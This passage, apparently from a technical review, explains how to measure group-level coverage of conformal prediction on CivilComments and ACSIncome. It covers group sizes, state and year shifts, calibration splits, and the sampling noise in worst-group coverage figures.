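Sex has two codes. Age is recorded in whole years, so researchers can divide it into whatever ranges they like. The state is not one of the ten features, but the copy of the 2018 data on OpenML, a public repository, includes it as an extra column. Researchers can therefore check coverage by state without giving the model the state as an input, as Bairaktari and colleagues do.

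Crossing race with sex gives 18 groups, and crossing these with the 51 places gives 918. The average group would have about 1,800 records, but the actual sizes are very uneven. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) counts the records that pass similar filters in the 2019 survey, with the seven smaller race codes merged into "other". The table shows record counts for six states, calculated by multiplying the paper's percentages by its state totals.

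| State | All records | White | Black | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| California | 197,193 | 121,096 | 8,538 | 67,558 |
| Georgia | 51,032 | 34,896 | 11,768 | 4,368 |
| Mississippi | 13,159 | 8,742 | 3,937 | 482 |
| Maine | 7,104 | 6,766 | 74 | 264 |
| Montana | 5,547 | 5,105 | 20 | 422 |
| Wyoming | 3,154 | 2,874 | 19 | 261 |

A state with fewer records overall can have more for a given group. Georgia has about a quarter as many records as California but more Black records. Wyoming has only 19 Black records, too few for separate calibration. A study that sets aside 20% of the data for calibration, as *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* does, would have about four of them. At least nine are needed for a 90% target, so every range would be unlimited. Dividing the group by sex would leave about two calibration records for each sex.

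Both 2022 studies test seven overlapping groups: the two sexes and the five race codes with the most data. People with the other four race codes stay in the data and count towards coverage for their sex, but neither study checks whether the prediction sets work for them as a group. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* runs its experiments only on the ten largest states.

*An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) merges the smallest Native American and Pacific Islander groups instead. This leaves six groups in its data from twelve western states. The smallest has 4,879 of 214,054 training records, and 22.9% of its members earn more than $50,000, compared with 39.8% of everyone else. As with the merged identities in CivilComments, merging these groups can hide poor coverage for one of them.

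States are larger groups, but the number of usable ones falls quickly if each must supply the same amount of data. By Ghodsi and colleagues' counts, only 31 states have at least 16,000 records. The original microdata also includes smaller areas. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses areas that the Census Bureau draws to contain at least 100,000 residents. It studies the incomes of 12,285 recent immigrants in 265 such areas in California, an average of 46 per area.

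Ding and colleagues warn that trends in small states may be noisy and that conclusions from a few members of an ethnic group may be highly inaccurate. They add that testing on such groups can create an illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

### What changes between states and years

A random split of ACSIncome draws the calibration and test data from the same population. Because the data are also divided by state and year, researchers can test a model on a population that differs from the one it was trained on.

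Ding and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on data from California, Texas, Indiana or New York and tested each model on the other 49 states. They measured accuracy and the difference between the shares of White and Black people whom the model predicted to have incomes above $50,000. Both measures could rise or fall unpredictably in other states. Even when they adjusted a model to remove this difference in the state it was trained on, the difference could reappear elsewhere.

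Changes over time were smaller. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the difference between White and Black people stayed almost constant. Part of the fall may come from the fixed $50,000 threshold, since wages rise and more people cross it each year.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) also found larger differences between places than between years. It trained a model on California data from 2014 and measured how easily a detector could distinguish new data by how the model used each feature. The most similar data came from California in 2018, and the least similar from Kansas in 2018. The features that distinguished Kansas included place of birth, race and working hours.

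Coverage depends on whether only the inputs change, as in covariate shift, or their relation to income changes too, so that people with the same record earn more or less than before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, separate these effects in a benchmark called WhyShift. Their method weights the records from two states so that both samples have the same mix of inputs, drawn from the kinds of people common in both. Any difference in accuracy remaining between the weighted samples must come from the relation of inputs to income, and the rest of the drop in accuracy between the states comes from the inputs.

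The table shows their results for gradient-boosted trees trained on Californian data to predict the yes-or-no label.

| Change in population | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to the relation of inputs to income |
|---|---:|---:|
| California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues constructed a subpopulation shift in age by dividing Californians at age 25, drawing 80% of the training data from the younger group, and reversing the proportions for testing. If the groups are races, the move from California to Puerto Rico is a within-group shift, so coverage can fall even in a group that met the target in California.

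The pattern extends beyond income. WhyShift also includes data on health insurance, changes of address, taxi rides and traffic accidents. Liu, Wang and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, a change in the relation between inputs and answers accounted for over half of the drop.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to important inputs missing from records like these. When a model trained on California data was applied to Puerto Rico, its problems were concentrated among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Because English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the survey. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding it did not significantly improve accuracy in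 South Dakota, so a feature that helps in one place may not help in another.

Differences between demographic groups appear much smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by race and sex, then tested it on the smallest. Its error was only slightly higher than that of the best model for the smallest group, which suggests that inputs relate to the yes-or-no label in a similar way across these groups. The spread of incomes in dollars may still differ between groups, and the width of a prediction range depends on that spread.

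Not every move between places causes a large drop. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) sets the income threshold at $56,000, tests models on different regions of the country, and reports a gap of only 1.25 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose their examples to represent a wide range of shifts, so the drops for Puerto Rico and South Dakota are not estimates for a typical pair of states. Real shifts also rarely fit a single type exactly. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* examines changes across states and across the years 2014 to 2018, and finds that they only approximately fit the assumptions of covariate shift or label shift.

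These studies measure accuracy or fairness, so they indicate where coverage may fall but not by how much. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* does test coverage between states, using 103,021 records from New York for training and 4,899 from South Dakota for testing. The two states differ in both the inputs and how those inputs relate to income.

### Survey weights, edited records and the age of the data

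Ding and colleagues note that the sample must be weighted to represent the US population. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) explains that each survey response has a sampling weight, which statisticians use to estimate figures for the whole population. A weight of 100 means that the record stands for about 100 people. The widely available 2018 copy on OpenML has only the ten features, the income and the state code, so a study that uses it counts every record equally.

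Weighting the records can change a coverage figure. Suppose half of the test records represent 50 people each and have 95% coverage, while the other half represent 150 people each and have 80% coverage. Coverage is then 87.5% of records but only about 84% of people. Similarly, without weights, the guarantee of split conformal prediction applies to a new record from the sample, not to a random American worker.

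The survey samples homes, so several members of one household can be in the data. The original files show who lives together, but ACSIncome omits these links. A random split can put one spouse in the calibration set and the other in the test set. The records are still exchangeable under such a split, but the spouses' incomes may be related. A group of 1,000 records can therefore contain less independent evidence than 1,000 records from unrelated people.

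The Census Bureau edits the records before publishing them. It caps extreme values of some variables, recording working hours above 99 a week as 99, for example, and fills in some missing answers. When the Bureau has filled in a person's income, a coverage test checks whether the range contains the Bureau's estimate rather than the person's real income, which is unknown.

To protect privacy, the Bureau also withholds exact locations. *Interpolating Population Distributions using Public-use Data* (2018) notes that the smallest areas identified in the microdata have at least 100,000 residents, so nobody can use the data to check coverage for a single neighbourhood. Some risks remain. Ding and colleagues mention attacks that reconstruct personal data by combining census releases with other sources, and they ask users not to try to identify anyone.

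All the data come from the United States, which Ding and colleagues call an obvious limitation. They designed the datasets to compare algorithms, so they also advise against drawing conclusions about inequality from these datasets alone.

Some researchers have used data from beyond the original years, but 2018 is still a common reference point. Ghodsi and colleagues used the 2019 survey, and Liu, Wang and colleagues built a health insurance task with data from 2010 to 2021. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) used 2022 responses and again found a problem with small minorities, as estimates of average income were very uncertain for most racial groups in Maine. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which studies shifts between states and years, still describes ACSIncome with the 2018 count of 1,664,500 records. Wages and prices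 have risen considerably since 2018, so income ranges calibrated on that year's data would probably be too low for workers in 2026.

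## How are calibration and test sets drawn, and what change of population do they test?

A coverage experiment on CivilComments or ACSIncome needs separate datasets to train the model, calibrate the threshold and measure coverage. Most researchers draw the calibration and test sets at random from the same population, then measure coverage for each group. This design tests no change of population, but a short calculation from its results can predict coverage when the proportions of the groups change. Other ways of dividing the data test for changes that this calculation leaves out.

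### Why group coverage protects against new proportions

Suppose K groups partition the population, so that every case belongs to exactly one of them. Let λₖ be the share of group k and cₖ the coverage within it, for a threshold that stays the same throughout. In these symbols, the sum from the earlier two-group example is

marginal coverage = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₖcₖ.

A subpopulation shift changes the shares from λ to λ′ but keeps every cₖ the same, so the new coverage is the same sum with λ′ in place of λ.

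If coverage is at least 90% in every group, it is at least 90% in every possible mix of those groups. Conversely, if one group has 85% coverage, so does a population consisting only of that group. Protecting against every change in group proportions is therefore the same as achieving target coverage in every group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equivalence for a classifier's errors, where minimising the highest error over all mixtures of groups means minimising the error of the worst group.

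The formula bounds the effect of smaller shifts. If a share s of the population moves from some groups to others, overall coverage changes by at most s times the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. If group coverages range from 84% to 94%, moving a fifth of the population lowers overall coverage by at most two percentage points.

A low average coverage deviation gives much less protection. With an average of one point over sixteen groups, fifteen groups could be exactly on target and one could be 16 points below it. If that group came to dominate the population, coverage would approach 74%.

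### Overlapping groups and comments without an identity

A comment in CivilComments can mention several identities or none, so the sixteen groups do not partition the comments. Describing a change of population therefore requires a factor w(x, y) that multiplies the frequency of comments with text x and label y. For example, w = 2 means that such comments become twice as frequent.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove for their method that coverage stays close to the target for a whole family of such changes. To construct a member of the family, give each group a number β, and let w for a comment be the sum of the numbers of all the groups it belongs to. The new coverage then differs from the target by the sum, over all groups, of

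β × (the group's old share) × (the group's coverage − the target).

If every group is exactly at the target, every term is zero. If we know only that each group is at or above the target, the result still holds as long as no β is negative.

The family contains every possible change in proportions when groups partition the population, because each case then has a single β, but not when groups overlap. The invented numbers below illustrate this for toxic comments.

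| Identities mentioned | Comments | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black only | 800 | 95% |
| LGBTQ only | 800 | 95% |
| Both | 100 | 50% |

Coverage is exactly 90% among the 900 comments that mention Black people and among the 900 that mention LGBTQ people. Suppose comments that mention both become as common as those that mention only Black people or only LGBTQ people, with 800 of each of the three kinds. Coverage over all 2,400 comments falls to 80%. No choice of β produces this change, since comments that mention both would need w = 8 while the others keep w = 1. The composition of each group has changed, so this is a within-group shift. A separate group for every combination of identities would detect the problem but is too fine for this dataset. One extra group for comments that mention two or more identities is a workable compromise.

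Comments that mention none of the eight identities, at least 46% of the test set, leave a larger gap. They belong to no group, so w is always 0 for them, and the result applies only to populations that contain no such comments. This excludes the present population, where w = 1 for every comment. An experiment should therefore add two groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments without an identity. It should also report coverage for the whole test set, because even with the added groups, overlap can leave marginal coverage somewhat below 90% while every group is on target.

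Defining the added groups with the WILDS package's *identity_any* field would leave some comments out of every group, because Koh and colleagues built the field from all the original identities, including those without a group of their own. For example, a comment that mentions only Asian people counts as having an identity in this field but belongs to none of the sixteen groups. Selecting comments for which all eight identity labels are zero includes these comments.

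Some versions of the dataset seem to omit comments that mention no identity. The test set that Yang and colleagues use has 71,854 comments, exactly the sum of the sixteen group sizes in the official test set. This suggests that their version includes a comment once for every identity it mentions and omits the rest. Anyone who reshuffles such data has to keep all copies of a comment in the same set. Otherwise, the same comment can be used both to set the threshold and to test it.

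### Reshuffling at random

In the most common design, the researcher pools the data left over from training, splits the pool at random into a calibration set and a test set, and repeats the split many times. The random split makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, since simple random sampling is exchangeable with or without replacement, as Wieczorek (2023) points out in *Design-based conformal prediction*. The guarantee therefore holds for other cases from the same pool, wherever the pool came from.

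The guarantee also helps check the code. If no scores tie, the marginal coverage of split conformal prediction, averaged over many random splits, must fall within the two bounds given earlier. If it is clearly outside them, there is probably a mistake, such as calibrating on training cases.

Split conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage within each group, so low coverage in one group is not a mistake of this kind. The experiment is designed to measure group coverage, and the mixture formula uses it to predict coverage for other group proportions. If a method does guarantee group coverage, a shortfall larger than chance would explain means that one of the method's assumptions has failed. For instance, the method might have to estimate each case's group and do so badly.

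### Resampling the proportions

A researcher can create a subpopulation shift directly by keeping the calibration set unchanged and selecting test cases so that the group proportions differ from those in the calibration set. Calibration and test cases are then exchangeable within each group but not overall. The marginal coverage guarantee therefore no longer holds, but a guarantee of coverage within each group still does.

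For a method with a fixed threshold, this experiment adds little information beyond the group coverages. If the groups partition the data, the mixture formula gives the result up to sampling noise. Resampling is informative for methods that adapt to the test population.

Bhattacharyya and Barber study such a method for the case where the new shares are known. Each calibration score from group k gets the weight qₖ/nₖ, where qₖ is the group's new share and nₖ is the number of its calibration cases. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores. Suppose the calibration set has 4,000 non-toxic and 500 toxic comments, and the new population has equal numbers of both. Each toxic comment then counts eight times as much as a non-toxic one. The method does not require the group label of any test case, and its guaranteed coverage is slightly below the target. A larger shortfall would mean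 that the assumed shares are wrong or that the data within the groups have changed.

If the new group shares are unknown, they have to be estimated from the test inputs. Wang and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which group each case belongs to, and use its predictions to weight the calibration scores. Their guarantee assumes that this classifier is accurate, at least on average within each test population, so its errors can also cause poor coverage.

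Small groups limit how far one can resample. The official CivilComments test set has 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. Making them half of a 10,000-comment test set would require repeating each almost ten times, which adds no information. Reaching half by discarding other comments instead would leave a test set of only 1,040.

### Calibrating in one state or year and testing in another

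With ACSIncome, a researcher can also test a real change of population, for instance by calibrating on records from California and testing on records from Puerto Rico. Records from different places or years may not be exchangeable, even within a demographic group, so a guarantee of group coverage no longer applies either.

A guarantee is possible under covariate shift, when people with the same record have the same distribution of incomes in both places. One weights each calibration score by how much more common that kind of record is in the new place. If these weights are exact, marginal coverage again reaches the target. In practice they are estimates. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a result that if the weights average 1, the guarantee falls by half their average error, so an average error of 0.1 lowers a 90% guarantee to 85%. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With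 Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses such weights to carry prediction sets from an older survey to the present, and derives separate coverage bounds for subgroups.

When coverage drops in the new place, the cause can be a change in group shares, a change within the groups, or both. Measuring coverage by group in both places separates them:

change in coverage = Σ (λ′ₖ − λₖ)cₖ + Σ λ′ₖ(c′ₖ − cₖ).

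The sum on the left is the effect of changing the group shares while keeping the old group coverages, and the sum on the right is the effect of changes in coverage within groups. Suppose that in the old state two groups have shares of 80% and 20% and coverages of 92% and 82%, which gives 90% overall. In the new state, the shares are 60% and 40% and the coverages are 90% and 76%, which gives 84.4%. The new shares alone would have lowered coverage to 88%, so they account for 2.0 of the 5.6 points lost. Only this part was predictable from the old state and the new shares. Changes within the groups account for the other 3.6 points.

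Overall coverage can stay at 90% even when the population has changed. If incomes vary less in the new state, ranges from the old state are wider than necessary. The extra coverage for some people can hide a shortfall for others, so comparing coverage by group is useful here too.

### Leaving a group out of calibration

A harder test withholds a whole group from calibration and then measures coverage on that group alone, to imitate the arrival of a group that nobody planned for. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives conditions under which a guarantee can still hold. It treats the groups as random draws from a larger population of groups, as when a study picks classrooms in a city and then several children in each. The groups have to be exchangeable with one another, and so do the cases inside each group. This assumption, which the paper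 calls hierarchical exchangeability, is weaker than ordinary exchangeability because children in the same classroom may resemble each other more than children from different ones.

Their method assigns each whole group to either training or calibration. With K calibration groups, it gives each group a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among the group's cases. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely high score that represents the new group. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of these weighted scores. If no scores tie, coverage for a case from a new group lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

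The number of groups now matters in the way the number of cases did before. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration groups, and with ten groups, the threshold is the weighted 99% quantile of the observed scores. The resulting ranges are very wide. When *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* applied the method to immigrants' incomes in small areas of California, coverage was 98.3% for a 90% target and the average range was about $531,000 wide.

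This requirement rules out most demographic groups. Leaving one group out would leave seven of the eight identities in CivilComments, or eight of the nine race codes in ACSIncome, so every prediction set would contain every answer. The assumption would be implausible anyway, since the identities in CivilComments are a chosen list, not a random sample. States, small areas and articles are better candidates.

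So no useful guarantee applies to an omitted demographic group. Low coverage shows that the model fits this group worse than the groups in the calibration set, which is useful to know but doesn't contradict any theorem. Withholding the group from training as well makes the test even harder. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found almost no improvement over ordinary training when the test data contained attributes absent from the training data.

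### The official CivilComments splits

The official training, validation and test splits hold about 60%, 10% and 30% of the comments. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the articles rather than the individual comments, so all comments on an article are in the same split. They started with data from a public competition, whose training and test sets already had no articles in common. They moved articles from the old training set into a new validation set with as many articles as the old test set, and moved twice that number into the test set. This tripled the size of the test set, which gave them more accurate figures for the worst group.

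The WILDS website lists CivilComments as a case of subpopulation shift. The shift comes from the scoring, since the official splits have similar group proportions, as one would expect from random assignment. WILDS measures accuracy separately on each of sixteen groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims, as if the test population contained only that group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the sixteen results.

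A method that calibrates on the validation comments should therefore come close to 90% marginal coverage on the test comments, even if it has no protection against shift. Evidence of robustness has to come from the coverage within each group, not from this marginal figure.

### Comments on the same article

Bairaktari and colleagues pool the official validation and test splits, which gives 178,962 comments, and redistribute individual comments between calibration and test sets 100 times. They train the classifier once, on the official training comments. Pooling lets them vary the size of the calibration set, but it also puts comments on the same article in both the calibration and test sets.

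Comments on the same article share a topic and often mention the same identities, and some may reply to one another. If a classifier does poorly on one of them, it probably does poorly on others. Reshuffling by comment ensures that the calibration set includes comments on nearly every heavily commented article in the test set. The guarantee then applies to further comments on these articles, but a moderation system mostly classifies comments on articles published after it was calibrated.

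As an extreme example, suppose a group has 1,000 comments, of which 100 come from one article and have higher scores than all the rest. The target is 90%, and half the comments go to calibration.

- If one reshuffles by comment, about 50 of the difficult comments land on each side, and test coverage is about 90%.
- If one divides by article and the difficult article lands in the test set, the threshold covers 90% of the 400 other test comments and none of the 100 difficult ones. Coverage is 72%.
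- If the difficult article lands in the calibration set, it pushes the threshold above the scores of all the test comments. Coverage is 100%.

The two outcomes by article average 86%, and neither is close to the 90% that reshuffling by comment produces. With many articles of similar size, the differences would largely cancel. Reshuffling is therefore unlikely to distort marginal coverage on CivilComments much. The risk is greater for small groups, whose comments may come from a few articles on one news event, and for methods that fit a separate threshold to each group.

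It also depends on what a method learns from the calibration comments. A method that uses their text could learn to recognise topics that return in the test set. The method Bairaktari and colleagues test on CivilComments uses only the classifier's output and the toxicity label, so it has little opportunity to do this. They report results only for reshuffled comments, so the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would take little work, because the classifier would not need retraining and the original archive records which article each comment belongs to.

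### A recipe for CivilComments

1. Train the classifier on the text and toxicity labels of the 269,038 training comments. Set aside some of the training articles for choosing settings and deciding when to stop. If the validation comments serve this purpose, the chosen model will fit them slightly too well, and a threshold calibrated on them will be slightly too low.
2. Calibrate on the validation split and test on the test split. If group proportions are the same in both, the smallest group (toxic comments that mention other religions) has about 176 calibration comments. To get more, pool the two splits and divide them again by article. The pool contains about 6,000 comments per group on average, but only about 700 in the smallest.
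3. Measure coverage and the average number of labels per set in the sixteen groups. Do the same for toxic and non-toxic comments without any of the eight identities, for comments with two or more identities, and for the whole test set.
4. Repeat step 3 over many random divisions by article. Then run the same analysis with divisions by comment, and report both.

### A recipe for ACSIncome

Bairaktari and colleagues provide a recipe for measuring coverage by state, which is easy to extend to race and sex.

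1. Take the 31 states with at least 16,000 records. From each, draw 10,000 records for training, 4,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. This makes 310,000, 124,000 and 62,000 records. (The paper's appendix gives a training total of 31,000, which does not fit 10,000 per state.)
2. Replace each income by its logarithm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Remove the state from the inputs, then train gradient-boosted trees to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles.
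3. Calibrate with the score of conformalized quantile regression. Converting the ranges back to dollars does not change coverage, but it does change which ranges are widest, so widths should be in dollars.
4. Measure coverage in each state, then for each race and sex. Reshuffle the calibration and test records within each state and repeat, 100 times in the original experiment.

A test of a real change of population keeps the model fixed, calibrates it on one state or year, and measures coverage by group in another. A test on unseen states must leave whole states out of both training and calibration.

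The experiment draws equal numbers from every state, so a small state counts as much as California. Overall coverage is therefore the average of the state coverages, not coverage for a typical worker. The mixture formula gives coverage for the 31 states combined by multiplying each state's coverage by its share of workers and adding the results.

Even this figure leaves out the survey's sampling weights. Wieczorek shows that the weights affect calibration as well as testing, because each calibration score should count in proportion to the number of people its record represents. He notes that several conformal studies of a medical survey appear to have treated its records as exchangeable despite its complex sampling design. A plain random split of ACSIncome makes the same simplification, which is acceptable for comparing methods on the records themselves.

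The two datasets also differ in who knows a case's group, which determines the methods one can test on them.

| Stage | CivilComments: identities | ACSIncome: state | ACSIncome: race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Recorded, but not an input to the classifier | Recorded, but not an input to the model | Inputs to the model |
| Calibration | Available for calibrating by group | Available for calibrating by group | Available for calibrating by group |
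| Test | Hidden from the method, used only to measure coverage | Hidden from the method, used only to measure coverage | Known to the method and used to measure coverage |

A method that looks up a separate threshold for each race can therefore run on ACSIncome without changes to the data. For identities in CivilComments, or for states in the recipe above, a method has to infer the group from other information or use a threshold that doesn't require knowing the group. A study that supplies the hidden group labels at test time solves an easier problem, so its coverage figures are not comparable with those from studies that keep the labels hidden.

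## How many examples does a group need before its coverage can be judged?

With a 90% target, it takes about 900 test cases to measure a group's coverage to within two percentage points, and about 3,600 to measure it to within one. In the official CivilComments test set, fifteen of the sixteen groups have at least 900 comments, but only the five largest, all made up of non-toxic comments, have at least 3,600. A method that fits a separate threshold to each group also needs enough calibration cases in each, because an unlucky calibration sample can lower the group's true coverage. Comparing many groups at once is harder still, since chance alone makes coverage look too low in some of them.

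### The measures in use

Bairaktari and colleagues start from group miscoverage, the share of a group's test cases that the prediction sets get wrong:

M(G) = (test cases in G whose set misses the true answer) ÷ (test cases in G).

Group coverage is 1 − M(G). Experiments with K groups usually report one or more of these summaries:

- **Average coverage deviation:** (|M(G₁) − α| + … + |M(G_K) − α|) ÷ K
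- **Best–worst gap:** the highest group coverage minus the lowest
- **Worst-group coverage:** the lowest group coverage
- **Average set size:** the total number of labels in all prediction sets, or their total width, divided by the number of test cases

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, call the average coverage deviation CovGap and describe it as one of the most commonly used measures. The invented results below, for four methods with a target of 90% coverage, show how much this average can hide.

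| Method | Coverage in four groups | Average deviation | Best–worst gap | Worst-group coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 88%, 88%, 88%, 88% | 2 points | 0 points | 88% |
| B | 92%, 92%, 92%, 92% | 2 points | 0 points | 92% |
| C | 88%, 88%, 92%, 92% | 2 points | 4 points | 88% |
| D | 90%, 90%, 90%, 82% | 2 points | 8 points | 82% |

The average deviation is the same for all four, although only B meets the target in every group and D misses it by eight points in one. The best–worst gap does not distinguish A from B because it does not depend on the target. Worst-group coverage shows that D is the least safe, but it depends on a single group and would not change if the other three groups had 99% coverage and needlessly large sets.

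The average deviation also gives every group equal weight. The 520 toxic comments that mention other religions count as much as the 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women. This keeps large groups from dominating the average, but it gives the least reliable figures a large influence. Braun and colleagues describe a version that weights groups by size, which has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

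An average set size of one label on CivilComments could mean that every comment gets one label, or that half get both labels and half get an empty set, which would limit coverage to 50%. For incomes, Bairaktari and colleagues divide the label range into 100 equal bins and count the bin midpoints inside each prediction set. Each bin on their logarithmic scale spans about 10% in dollars, so the measure misses small differences in width.

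### Chance in the calibration sample

Suppose a method fits a threshold to one group using n calibration cases from that group. The group's true coverage, meaning the coverage over an unlimited number of test cases, depends on which calibration cases the researcher drew.

The size of this effect does not depend on the model. Replace each score by its percentile, the share of the whole group with a lower score. The percentiles of randomly drawn cases follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and a threshold's true coverage is simply its percentile. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Angelopoulos and colleagues state this result for independent cases without tied scores. The standard deviation is

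√[k(n + 1 − k) ÷ ((n + 1)²(n + 2))], or roughly √[α(1 − α) ÷ n].

At a 90% target, this is 3.0 points with 100 calibration cases and 0.9 points with 1,000. The official validation split of CivilComments has about 176 toxic comments that mention other religions, which gives 2.2 points.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the coverage guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail determines how often a calibration sample gives coverage well below that mean. With 100 calibration cases, true coverage falls below 85% for about one sample in eighteen.

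*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) calculates how many calibration cases are needed to keep true coverage close to the target with 90% probability. For a 90% target, staying within five percentage points takes 90 cases, within one point takes 2,429, and within half a point takes 9,733. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes, since true coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. A method that sets a separate threshold for each group needs this many calibration cases in every group.

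A threshold shared by all groups is computed from the whole calibration set, so chance affects it much less than a threshold computed from one group's examples. When the shared threshold comes out too low, coverage falls in every group.

### Chance in the test sample

The test sample adds a second error. If a group's true coverage is c and the test set contains m of its members, the measured coverage has a standard error of √[c(1 − c) ÷ m]. At 90% coverage, the standard error is 1.3 points for the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions and 0.25 points for the 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women. Ghodsi and colleagues counted only 19 records of Black people in Wyoming, so the standard error there would be 6.9 points even if all of them went into the test set.

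The figures of 900 and 3,600 test cases come from allowing two standard errors on either side of the measured coverage. Detecting a two-point shortfall takes more than 900. If a group's true coverage is 88%, a researcher needs about 1,850 test cases for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from 90%. These numbers assume independent cases, so a researcher would need more if the test set included several comments on the same article or several workers from the same household.

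When a group has its own threshold, its measured coverage varies with both the calibration sample and the test sample. Marques gives the exact distribution of the measured coverage, a beta-binomial. For 176 calibration comments and 520 test comments, its standard deviation is 2.6 points, so a measured coverage from about 85% to 95% is consistent with a method that works as intended.

The sizes of the calibration set and the group's test sample also matter when all groups share a threshold. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) studies a method that transforms the scores so that each group's distribution resembles the population's. Even when the transformation succeeds, measured coverage settles near the target only if both samples are large.

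### The worst of sixteen groups

If a group's true coverage is exactly 90%, its measured coverage will fall more than two standard errors from 90% about 5% of the time. With sixteen such groups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.954¹⁶, or about 53%, if the groups are independent. The group farthest from the target will typically be about two of its own standard errors away, and the group farthest below it will be about 1.8 below on average. For toxic comments that mention other religions, two standard errors below the target is 87.4%, which looks like a failure but may be chance.

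The groups in CivilComments overlap, so they are not independent, but the effect on the average coverage deviation doesn't depend on independence. Even if every group were exactly on target, groups the size of the official test groups would show an average deviation of about 0.5 points. With separate thresholds calibrated on the validation split, which is a third as large, the average deviation would be about 1 point. Near these levels, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods means little without an estimate of its error.

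The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage also widens as more groups are compared. On ACSIncome, Bairaktari and colleagues found that it grew with the number of states for every method they tested, which they link to a theoretical bound. Chance alone would also widen it. If every state's true coverage were on target and each state had 2,000 test records, the gap in a single test would average 0.8 percentage points with two states and 2.8 with 31.

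Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects most summaries of group differences, including the best–worst gap, the mean absolute deviation and the variance. All of them overstate the true differences, especially when groups are small. The variance is the easiest to correct:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error.

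Bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, does not remove the chance differences already present in measured group rates, and the resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and 5,000 people in total. The usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. With a correction for both sources of chance variation, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

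They also tested a classifier on UCI Adult, the predecessor of ACSIncome. With uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners it correctly identified appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals for these differences included zero, so equal performance remained possible.

Choosing the group before seeing the results avoids the worst-of-many effect. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) does this for predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, selecting the highest-risk group on each attribute in advance. When all groups shared one calibration, coverage was below target in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target level, although marginal coverage held throughout. Chance alone would put about half of the combinations below target. Many of the 68 results involve the same patients, so they are not independent, but a count this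 far above half is hard to attribute to chance.

### Why 100 reshuffles are not 100 datasets

Bairaktari and colleagues reshuffle their calibration and test cases 100 times. This averages out the effect of any particular split, but every split uses the same cases.

The smallest group in CivilComments has about 700 comments in the pooled validation and test splits. Under a common threshold, its average coverage over many reshuffles is close to the coverage of those 700 comments. If they happen to be harder than other comments of their kind, more reshuffling won't correct for that, so the standard error remains about 1.1 points. If half of the comments go into each test set, coverage also varies by about 1.1 points between reshuffles. Dividing this by √100 for 100 reshuffles, as if they were separate datasets, gives a standard error of about 0.1 points, which is ten times too small.

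Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much average marginal coverage varies over R trials. Its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, and is 0.13 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and 100 trials. The formula works when each trial reshuffles the same pool of cases, because marginal coverage depends only on how the scores rank, and a random shuffle makes every order equally likely. The average therefore ends up close to the target whether the pool is easy or hard, so it gives no information about the wider population.

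Coverage within a group that has its own threshold also averages near 90% over enough reshuffles, even if single calibrations are often five points off. To reveal this instability, a researcher has to measure how far coverage is from 90% in each reshuffle before averaging.

Reshuffling also leaves the trained classifier unchanged, so it can't capture variation between training runs. In Koh and colleagues' best result for worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, that accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between runs, so coverage in small groups probably varies between runs too.

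### Why 90% is an easy target on CivilComments

Koh and colleagues' DistilBERT baseline classifies 92.2% of test comments correctly, so returning only its highest-scoring label for every comment gives 92.2% marginal coverage, already above a 90% target. A conformal method can reach that target on average without adding second labels, and a randomised one can return some empty sets.

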